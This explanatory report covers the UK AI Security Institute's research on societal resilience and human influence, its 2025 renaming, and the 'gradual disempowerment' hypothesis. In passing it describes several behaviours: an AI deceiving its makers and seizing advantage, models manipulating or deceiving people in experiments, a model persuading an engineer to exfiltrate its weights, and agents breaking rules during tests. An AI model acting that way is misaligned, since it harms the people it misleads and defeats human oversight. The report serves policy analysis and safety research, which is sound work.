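# Societal resilience and human influence research at the UK AI Security Institute

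## What is the AI Security Institute, and what would a gradual loss of human agency be?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before companies release them, and tell ministers and officials what risks they find. Much of the work concerns technical hazards, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade attempts to control it. Two of its research areas concern AI's effects on society. *Societal resilience* covers the risks that emerge as AI becomes widely used, and *human influence* covers how AI systems change people's attitudes, feelings and behaviour.

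Those two areas are closely related to a concern that a group of AI researchers described in January 2025 and called *gradual disempowerment*. People could lose their say over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any AI system ever rebelling. This differs considerably from the loss of control that British ministers have recently warned about, and it is easy to confuse with more familiar fears about propaganda or crime.

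### The institute and its powers

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. In the foreword to the founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to prevent surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to set up a way to test powerful new models before launch.

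The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in the government's science department. In July 2026 the government divided that department's functions among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI's *About* page, which still names the old department, lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and over £15 million for research grants.

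AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access resumed after 17 days. By 12 October AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

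The government does listen to AISI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, drew on conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies when he warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. He had AISI publish its briefing letter to him and offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI's findings therefore change something only if a minister, an official or a company acts on them.

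### How people could lose influence by degrees

Human agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own views, make decisions and have those decisions take effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity as a whole might lose this capacity. The paper counts people as disempowered once they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

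Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and governments mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly. They give two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, which the paper calls explicit control. The institutions also need people to staff firms, pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and keep stories and customs alive. An institution that needs people has to keep them fed, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders value. The paper calls this dependence implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues think it is the main reason institutions serve people, and that it is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

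If AI does the same jobs better and more cheaply, the institutions need people less, and people lose the leverage behind the explicit controls. They gain little by striking when their employer has machines ready to take over, or by boycotting when they have hardly any money to spend. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a firm that doesn't, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers fears falling behind its rivals. The process could even begin before the machines are good enough. If people expect AI to take over a trade, they and their employers have little reason to invest in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. AI may also pursue whatever an institution already rewards, including the harmful parts. For example, media companies already tune their output to hold attention, and better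 tools would let them do it more ruthlessly.

The paper's economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and customers can pay mainly because they too do work that someone needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI does the work, wages will no longer be households' main source of income, and producers will have less reason to care what households want.

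Culture has had a different safeguard. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, pass on and respond to cultural material would weaken that safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the exchanges, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the character survived partly because machines reproduced it easily.

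Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes from their citizens, and citizens have less influence over them. A government that drew most of its income from the profits of AI companies might change in the same way. Automating the police and the army would remove another restraint on the government, since human officers can refuse an order.

Losses in one of these spheres worsen losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and so win looser rules and more profit. Citizens who get their news and advice through AI systems may find it harder to organise against the resulting policies.

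Gradual loss of agency could end in relative disempowerment or, more severely, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to detect early because economic growth, crime figures and public services could all improve while it was happening.

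### Would people not notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that people could surely see their influence slipping and use what they still had. Voters could demand a tax on AI companies, legislatures could reserve certain decisions for humans, and a public that disliked machine-made culture could avoid it. Governments already regulate markets, and public opinion already restrains governments. This is the main objection they have to answer, because someone could accept everything they assume about what AI will be able to do and still reject their conclusion.

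They answer that influence can run in either direction between linked institutions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, household budgets recover, but citizens then depend for their living on the continued goodwill of a state that no longer depends on them for revenue. Companies, governments and individuals also face the incentive to hand work to AI at the same time, so there may be no unaffected institution to rely on.

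This shows that the checks can fail, but not that they will. Tobacco is an ambiguous precedent, since many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the industry's resistance. The people who won that fight were voters, doctors and officials whom their governments still needed. If the hypothesis is right, a correction is much more likely to succeed while governments still need people, so the disagreement is partly about whether people would recognise the problem in time to act on it.

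A related argument by Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the hypothesis some support. He argues that separate harms from AI, including disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, could interact to cause far more damage than they would individually. He names the systemic disempowerment of humanity as a danger to take seriously alongside AI takeover. But he aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's possible benefits, so his paper gives little help in judging how likely these outcomes are.

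Evidence on that would have to come from measurement, which Kulveit and colleagues admit is difficult. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI have become. They would also test how well leading models can move people emotionally or write persuasive prose. For politics, one measure they propose is the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still follow it. All of these measures need careful interpretation. For example, a rise in delegated decisions could mean that people are handing over chores and keeping the choices they care about.

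### Takeover, misuse and ordinary persuasion

Gradual disempowerment differs from what British ministers usually mean by losing control of AI. The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight, and the Prime Minister's Office has warned of systems that improve themselves without human direction. In the best-known version of that fear, an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, perhaps deceives them for a while, and then seizes a decisive advantage. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

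Bales counts cyberattacks and the spread of biological weapons as criminal misuse, which has a culprit. Systemic harms, by contrast, come from the choices of many actors and can't be traced to a single event. Even if police arrested every criminal who uses AI, the argument about wages and taxes would still hold. The distinction is less clear for governments. A government that automates its security forces so that it no longer depends on its citizens is misusing AI and also removing one of the implicit controls.

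The hypothesis of a gradual loss of human agency applies if a few AI systems shape the views of very many people, or if their methods leave people less able to judge for themselves. Changing one person's mind is not a loss of agency on this scale. People persuade each other every day, often to everyone's benefit, and an AI system that persuades one voter has affected one vote. Because the hypothesis depends partly on the methods AI systems use, those methods need to be described exactly.

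### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and overreliance

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or behaviour through communication. Within this broad category, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Persuasion does not include coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, or nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

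Much of the evidence on whether AI can do these things comes from randomised controlled trials. Researchers assign people to different conditions at random, so the groups are alike on average before the trial starts. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the conditions.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who rated their view on a matter of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side. Any difference between the groups therefore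 reflects what the conversation added to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than giving the control group nothing to read.

The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Counting the tactics is therefore a poor way to measure their effect. A change of mind is not proof of manipulation either, since it may result from a good argument, which is why the researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

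People can overrely on AI without anyone trying to influence them. Overreliance means depending on AI output more than its reliability warrants, or so heavily that one can no longer manage without it. An official who approves an AI-drafted briefing without reading it is overrelying in the first sense, even if the draft is sound. The second sense applies even when the system is nearly always right. It is closest to the legislature that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where elected politicians still cast the votes but turn to AI to learn which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

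## What did the change of name in February 2025 alter?

When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it ruled out bias as a focus and created a separate team for crime. The institute continued its research on how AI influences people, and its work on societal resilience grew from a grants programme into an in-house team. Some observers wrongly concluded that it had stopped studying AI's effects on society altogether.

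### Social research before 2025

Social harms were part of the institute's purpose from the beginning. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which announced the institute in October 2023, Sunak (2023) promised that it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, by which he meant humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. He thought this unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it.

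The founding policy paper turned this promise into four priorities for testing: capabilities that malicious people could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk of losing control. Under effects on society, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed psychological impacts, loss of privacy, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. It also listed persuasion under misuse, alongside large-scale disinformation. The department stated that both safety and security were in scope.

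In February 2024 the institute hired Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on society. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, reported the hire in *Third progress report* (2024). Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) published early results on bias. Its staff had repeated an outside study of image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced the stereotypes.

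They had also designed their own test, in which a language model acted as a friend recommending careers to invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities. They wanted to know whether the advice would differ with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

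The staff chose to study career advice because it could affect people's later earnings. They treated the result as evidence of bias, but it also bears on influence, since a chatbot that many teenagers consult could steer large numbers of them according to class. They planned to use more realistic conversations in their next studies and to concentrate on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning effects on how people feel and on what they believe and why. A year before the change of name, the institute was already moving from bias towards the subject it now calls human influence.

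The institute published one study on that subject before 2025. In March 2024, it and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 British adults how humanlike chatbots should be. Because people tend to agree with survey statements, the researchers wrote two opposite versions of each one and showed each version to half the sample. *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports that 61% objected to chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, and 19% found it acceptable. The survey measured people's opinions of humanlike chatbots, not the chatbots' effects on them.

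Societal resilience also had a forerunner. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, Hogarth wrote that many risks come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself, so the institute also had to ask "whether society is resilient". Ministers announced grants for outside researchers to study this, intending to broaden the institute's remit, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. By October, the institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* had named the field "systemic AI safety" and described it as a key area of focus.

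Three months before the change of name, the institute's leaders still counted society among their main subjects. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, listed five targets of the institute's tests, including AI's impact on society, and named the persuasion and manipulation of whole populations as a risk to measure. However, social research was less visible than the rest. The first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards, but not society.

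### What ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers from making child abuse images with AI. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

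Most of the argument that followed was about one sentence in this press release, where the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Later in the release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The two statements are hard to reconcile because the institute had published tests for bias only a year earlier.

Kyle described the exclusion more strongly in his Munich speech than in a written statement to Parliament ten days later. In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias, because they were scientists and not politicians. But nobody can test career advice for bias without deciding what would count as biased. The written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the team's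 work "doesn't centre on" these matters and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. This version is easier to defend, since bias had only ever been one subject among many.

On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons select committee on science, innovation and technology, to explain where the work on bias would go. His department would handle it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of countering bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. As Kyle describes them, neither programme tests the most advanced models for bias before release. AISI has the access and staff to do that, so moving the work to other programmes may have meant giving up pre-release testing for bias.

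Kyle also warned in the letter that future risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown, but that Britain could not ignore them while it was deploying AI across its economy, society and critical infrastructure. He made the same argument in the written statement. In Munich he had gone further, saying that a loss of control over advanced AI would be catastrophic and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The government left all of this out of the press release.

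These warnings are closer to AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Kyle had in mind systems that act without human direction, and he did not mention persuasion, overreliance or dependence on AI in the speech, the letter or the written statement. But he did connect the danger to the spread of AI through ordinary life, which is a reason to study how people use these systems as well as what the systems can do in a laboratory.

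### The critics and the chair's defence

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He argued that a narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including some that ministers had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also found it unclear whether anyone else in government would take the work on. Kyle partly answered that question ten days later, in a letter to Onwurah that named two programmes.

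Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in the same newspaper that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a different criticism, which focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory. She argued that the most advanced models have security weaknesses themselves, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear such systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

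Khlaaf's objection would have applied equally under the old name, because the institute has always depended on companies' cooperation. The timing of the announcement gave the objection some force, because the same press release publicised a government agreement with Anthropic on bringing AI into public services. A separate government unit had negotiated that agreement, but Anthropic's chief executive also promised in the press release to keep working with AISI.

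Meyer (2025), a journalist, made the broadest claim. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, he wrote in Fortune that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. He suggested that Britain was following the new Trump administration, and noted that both countries had refused that week to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle's explanation was that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. The timing makes Meyer's suggestion plausible, but none of the ministers' public statements confirms it.

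Hogarth had offered a defence in the press release, before the critics spoke. He wrote that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and that its scientists evaluate serious risks to the public. Meyer asked him why the institute had dropped societal risks and the danger of uncontrolled AI, but did not report an answer.

The first technical results suggest that Hogarth was right about the emphasis, but his statement leaves out much of the institute's history. The founding paper had listed effects on society as one of four priorities. Hogarth himself had announced Summerfield's appointment to study those effects, and he had called the testing of advanced models a "sociotechnical" project, meaning one that examines people and institutions along with the technology.

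### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, and it is a better guide to what changed than anything people said in February. *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's work on specific risks into six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that has good uses but could also be used to cause harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

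Meyer was therefore wrong about societal risks, to which AISI gave two of the six domains. He was also wrong about loss of control, which is the concern of the autonomous systems domain and of separate teams that look for solutions. He was writing three months before the agenda appeared, with little more than a press release to go on. Birtwistle was right about bias, which has no place in any of the six. His wider fear, that a whole range of social harms would go unaddressed, proved too pessimistic, because most of the other social subjects in the original remit reappear in the agenda:

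| Subject | Before February 2025 | In the May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Tests of image generators and of career advice | In none of the six domains |
| Misinformation | Part of the 2023 remit; a topic for grants | Societal resilience, as the mass spread of AI-generated content |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the 2023 remit | Human influence |
| Emotional bonds with chatbots | Survey of public attitudes | Human influence |
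| Changes in the labour market | A topic for grants | Societal resilience, as a threat to economic stability |
| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime, as part of misuse | Criminal misuse, with its own team |
| Loss of control | Part of the 2023 remit | Autonomous systems |

Even the 2024 test of career advice, which examined whether a model advised richer and poorer teenagers differently, has a partial successor. As part of its human influence research, AISI plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. A study of the average effect could miss differences between groups unless the researchers also compare them, which the agenda doesn't rule out. AISI does plan to check whether some groups are easier to deceive in a separate study of deception.

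AISI's stated reasons for studying society have changed more than the subjects it studies. In early 2024 it chose areas where the risks were significant and plausible and where it had the expertise or could find partners who did. In its 2025 agenda it looks for severe and widespread harm and threats to national security. It therefore warns that large-scale manipulation could cause social instability, and it describes a model's ability to deceive people as one step towards a possible loss of control.

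This is a reasonable way for a security institute to set priorities, but it may favour sudden or visible harms. A market crash or a power grid failure is easy to present as a security threat, but relative disempowerment would be much harder to present that way because no institution would visibly fail.

### How much of the social research carried over?

AISI seems to have kept its human influence research after the change of name. In its agenda, it describes laboratory studies and surveys already under way, and gives the survey on humanlike chatbots as a recent example. Its website now lists that survey under "Human Influence", but the label may have been added later, so it doesn't prove that a team of that name existed in 2024, when Summerfield's area was called "societal impacts".

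Societal resilience research is less clearly something AISI kept from before the change of name. AISI calls it "a new research activity for 2025" and describes most of its methods as things the team will do or plans to do. The earlier grants did continue. On 3 April 2025, seven weeks after Kyle's speech, AISI announced 20 winning projects in *Strengthening AI resilience*, some of them on misinformation and on how automation affects workers' skills. That summer, in *Navigating the uncharted*, it introduced a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use advanced AI and report the risks to the government.

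AISI has not said publicly whether it decided to create this team before or after February 2025. If it decided before, the change of name did not stop the plan, and if it decided after, the institute expanded its social research even though the new name seemed to imply it would do less.

Both research streams have continued. AISI still lists them among its research areas, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience and other subjects. On its *Blog*, AISI labels four posts from after the change of name as human influence research, compared with one from before it. The latest of the four dates from June 2026, and most of the posts from July to October of that year concern cyberattacks, biology and AI agents that break rules during tests. The posts are weak evidence of the amount of research, because some carry no label and a large study can take more than a year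 to appear.

The public record also contains no budget for either stream. The AI Security Institute reports annual funding only for the whole organisation and publishes no breakdown of money or staff by team. Outsiders therefore could not tell if a stream had lost most of its researchers or doubled in size while keeping its name and its place in the agenda.

AISI also keeps much of its work secret. It writes in the agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive, and it has released only some of its test results since it began. This makes it difficult to judge Kyle's promise that the work "won't change". AISI's blog lists no study of bias between the tests of February 2024 and the change of name a year later. Perhaps the staff had already stopped studying bias, in which case Kyle was close to the truth and the government turned an existing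 practice into a rule. But if they were still testing models for bias without publishing the results, the announcement ended ongoing research and his promise was wrong.

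## What were the two research streams set up to study?

AISI's plans for human influence research have changed little since it published them in May 2025, but its plans for societal resilience have moved towards crime and psychological harm. By June 2026 its job adverts no longer mentioned overreliance, the original subject closest to gradual disempowerment.

### Human influence

In its agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) begins its case for this research by arguing that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, the systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them quietly in directions they wouldn't want. A person influenced in this way loses some autonomy, and AISI fears that manipulating large groups could cause social instability.

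Kulveit and colleagues see delegating decisions to AI systems as the danger, whether or not the systems manipulate anyone. AISI worries instead about what a system might do to people who rely on it, so its human influence stream would not cover a system that took over people's decisions without trying to influence them.

AISI divides the subject by how people are vulnerable. They may give in to overt persuasion, deception or manipulation, which AISI describes as deliberate attempts to reduce someone's autonomy of thought or action. They may form one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot or virtual character, known as parasocial relationships, and become easier to manipulate. Or a system may change what they think, feel or do without their noticing, for someone's commercial or political ends.

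The description of overt influence is too broad because it counts all persuasion as reducing autonomy, including the rational persuasion that Akbulut and colleagues distinguish from manipulation. Anyone who adopts AISI's wording could easily mistake a large change of opinion for a large loss of autonomy.

The team mostly runs laboratory studies with human users. One study in the agenda is a guessing game in which a detective chats freely with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The researchers tell some targets to be honest and others to lie, so the detective has to ask questions that would expose a lie. Either player can be a person or a chatbot, which AISI designed to seem as human as possible. The game tests how well the chatbot reads people as the detective and how well it deceives them as the target. AISI also wants to learn which deceptive strategies it uses and how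 well it can extract personal information. Wrongly guessing a stranger's gender harms nobody, which makes the experiment ethical but also makes its results a weaker guide to lies about money or politics, where people have more reason to be suspicious.

A second reason AISI's researchers study influence is that it could help an AI system escape human control. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, one of them called the subject "foundational" to other threats. For example, a system might get a person to help copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of its developer's computers. The speaker divided the subject into a model's ability to misinform users deliberately and strategically, to convince them to adopt beliefs or take actions, and to seek relationships with them.

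This argument is about takeover, which might require only one engineer to make one bad decision. A test of whether a model can fool a determined detective is more informative about takeover than about gradual disempowerment, which would require influence on a far larger scale.

The team's later plans include testing how persuasive models are when they use images and speech as well as text. The team also wants to know whether models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends, and whether long contact with a relationship-seeking model changes what people want.

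In *Research Assistant*, a job advert with a deadline of 1 June 2026, AISI described the team's purpose slightly differently, as measuring AI's effects on users to identify risks to "human agency and wellbeing". The research topics include persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice, theory of mind, humanlike behaviour, sycophancy and emotional relationships with AI. Adding wellbeing widens the remit, because someone could become unhappier after months with an AI companion that never manipulated them.

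AISI doesn't define agency in the advert, but it refers to effects on "human users", which suggests it means the agency of individuals rather than of humanity as a whole. People's votes and work could count for less and less even while each person remained free to make up their own mind, and a study of individual users would not detect that loss of influence.

The list of topics doesn't include imperceptible influence for commercial or political ends, though the list may be incomplete, and sycophancy can affect a user who hasn't noticed it. A company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to favour an advertiser or a political party would reach all its users at once, so this vulnerability may matter more for collective agency than the other two. It is also the hardest to study, because people can't report an influence they didn't notice, and outside researchers may not know what the company changed.

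### Societal resilience and its changing list of risks

Societal resilience research examines the setting in which people use AI, rather than the model itself. AISI explained this distinction to applicants for its 2024 grants in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. In its misinformation example, a project to maintain people's trust in legitimate content while AI output is often unreliable was eligible, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was not, because that would change the model. AISI applied the same distinction to cyberattacks. Most of its tests measure whether a model can help an attacker, while systemic research examines whether the power grid or the hospital could withstand the attack.

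AISI was recruiting for a Societal Resilience team by April 2025, three months before it introduced the team on its blog. According to another AISI job advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, recruits would gather large datasets on who was adopting AI, how they used it and what went wrong. In the agenda a month later, AISI said it didn't know how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast it would spread, or how well Britain could cope. The team also planned interviews, case studies and field observations, since usage figures alone would not show why people relied on a system.

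AISI wanted to focus on settings where people encounter AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to". This extends the research beyond individual users. For example, a patient doesn't choose whether a hospital uses AI to set priorities, and may not know that it does. This is the part of the two streams' plans closest to the worry that people are losing their say over institutions.

The agenda gave six examples of large-scale risks, but AISI soon changed the list, and in July 2025 it chose four priorities. AISI's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* described the team's subjects again in December, and its *Research Engineer* advertised for a team called Societal Impacts in June 2026. One of the newer subjects is social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

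| Risk | May 2025 agenda | July 2025 priorities | December 2025 advert | June 2026 advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on AI | Yes | Yes, for critical decisions | Yes, on systems that are not robust enough | No |
| Instability from interacting AI agents | Yes, in markets or communications | Yes, in finance | No | No |
| Harm to health or security from unreliable output | Yes | Partly, under overreliance | No | No |
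| AI built into critical infrastructure | Yes | Partly, under overreliance | No | No |
| Changes in the labour market | Yes | Monitoring only | No | No |
| Mass AI content and trust in information | Yes | Monitoring only | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional dependence and wellbeing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious social engineering | No | No | Yes | Yes |

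Some of the additions came from elsewhere in the agenda, where emotional bonds belonged to human influence and fraud to criminal misuse.

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had looked for risks that current or near-term systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it could feasibly track and mitigate. These criteria are sensible for a small new team, but they make it harder to include subjects such as the labour market. Statisticians can track the share of national income that goes to wages, but a research institute can do little to raise it. The criteria also make it harder to include slow changes, as does the agenda's emphasis on security threats.

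AISI narrowed its idea of overreliance and then stopped using the word. In the 2024 call for grant applications, overreliance included acting on wrong output and being unprepared if an AI system suddenly became unavailable. AISI also asked how existing power dynamics affect reliance, and allowed that society might rely on AI too little. In July 2025 it was mainly concerned with energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, where a failure could be catastrophic. By December it was referring to "insufficiently robust systems". That description leaves out dependable systems, however much people have handed over to them. But gradual disempowerment is most likely when systems are dependable, because nobody has an obvious reason to take the work back.

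Two of the four subjects in the June 2026 advert, crime and social engineering, involve someone who means harm. The other two, trust in information and psychological wellbeing, can decline without anyone intending it, so the team has not narrowed its focus to crime. But none of the four concerns who does the work or makes the decisions.

### Was the team renamed or merged?

AISI has not announced a merger or a new name. Societal Impacts is the older name. Summerfield's area was called that in 2024, and an AI Security Institute advert from around February 2025 describes a Societal Impacts team with the same four subjects as the June 2026 advert. The older advert uses both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute", so AISI may have written parts of it before the organisation's name changed. When AISI recruited for Societal Resilience in April 2025, it placed the new team under Summerfield,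 whose title was Societal Impacts Research Director.

The two field-specific example projects in the June 2026 advert also suggest a larger unit. One is a game in which several people and AI systems talk to each other, much like the guessing game in the human influence agenda. The other would collect and analyse publicly available AI agents, similar to a study AISI published in March 2026 under the label Societal Resilience. Societal Impacts is therefore probably an umbrella for both streams. A full merger is less likely, because AISI advertised separately for Human Influence that spring and still lists the two streams separately.

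This makes the missing subjects harder to interpret. If AISI reused a standard description of the whole unit, it may have left out overreliance without deciding to stop studying it. AISI is more likely to have dropped financial instability, or at least set it aside, since that subject was already missing in December. Other staff seem to have taken over work on the labour market. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of workplace productivity, carried out alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, and labelled it "Analysis".

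### Measuring how well a country would cope

Researchers need to define resilience before they can measure it, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to do so. One of the four authors, Rebecca Anselmetti, works at AISI, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue that testing a model alone gives a poor estimate of risk, because the same model could do far more damage in a country with weak hospitals and outdated software.

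The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the society can do immediately after a shock, such as using emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk over years, such as training more security specialists. Researchers choose measurable indicators for each part and then combine public statistics with the judgement of experts or officials.

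Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia for two kinds of risk, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They found some gaps, including in medical stockpiles and in government departments' cybersecurity. They did not give the country an overall score, partly because they had no definition of adequate resilience, or comparable results from other countries, to judge its figures against. Many of their data sources were rankings, which show only that one country does better than another. Recent data was also often hard to find.

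The framework suits sudden events better than slow ones, because coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock, and a gradual loss of influence might never produce one. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest tax revenue as a share of GDP as one indicator of a capable state. A government that took most of its revenue from AI companies could do well on that measure even though its citizens had lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues think they get from paying taxes. To use the framework for gradual disempowerment, researchers would need to record where the revenue came from and repeat the assessment over time. Gandhi and colleagues describe their assessment as a snapshot and suggest adding data over time in later versions.

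### The grants

AISI has run two schemes that pay outside researchers to study society. The first, Systemic AI Safety, drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 winners in April 2025. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million. The government had announced £8.5 million for this research in May 2024. AISI had planned later phases, which might have used the rest, but it has not announced one on its blog.

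Most of the projects concern safety in particular sectors or the behaviour of AI agents, but a few come close to human agency:

- At Ulster University, John Keers, Jun Liu and Niall McCarroll are studying the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. A court's ruling is an exercise of state power, so this is a direct case of handing over a decision that affects other people.
- Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads Work for AI Safety, on what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks. AISI mentions risk training for union workers among the funded research, and this is probably the project it means. Unions are one of the few ways in which employees can influence how their employer introduces AI.
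- Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, are working on hard choices. Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. A system that ranks such options anyway may be settling a question that people should settle for themselves.

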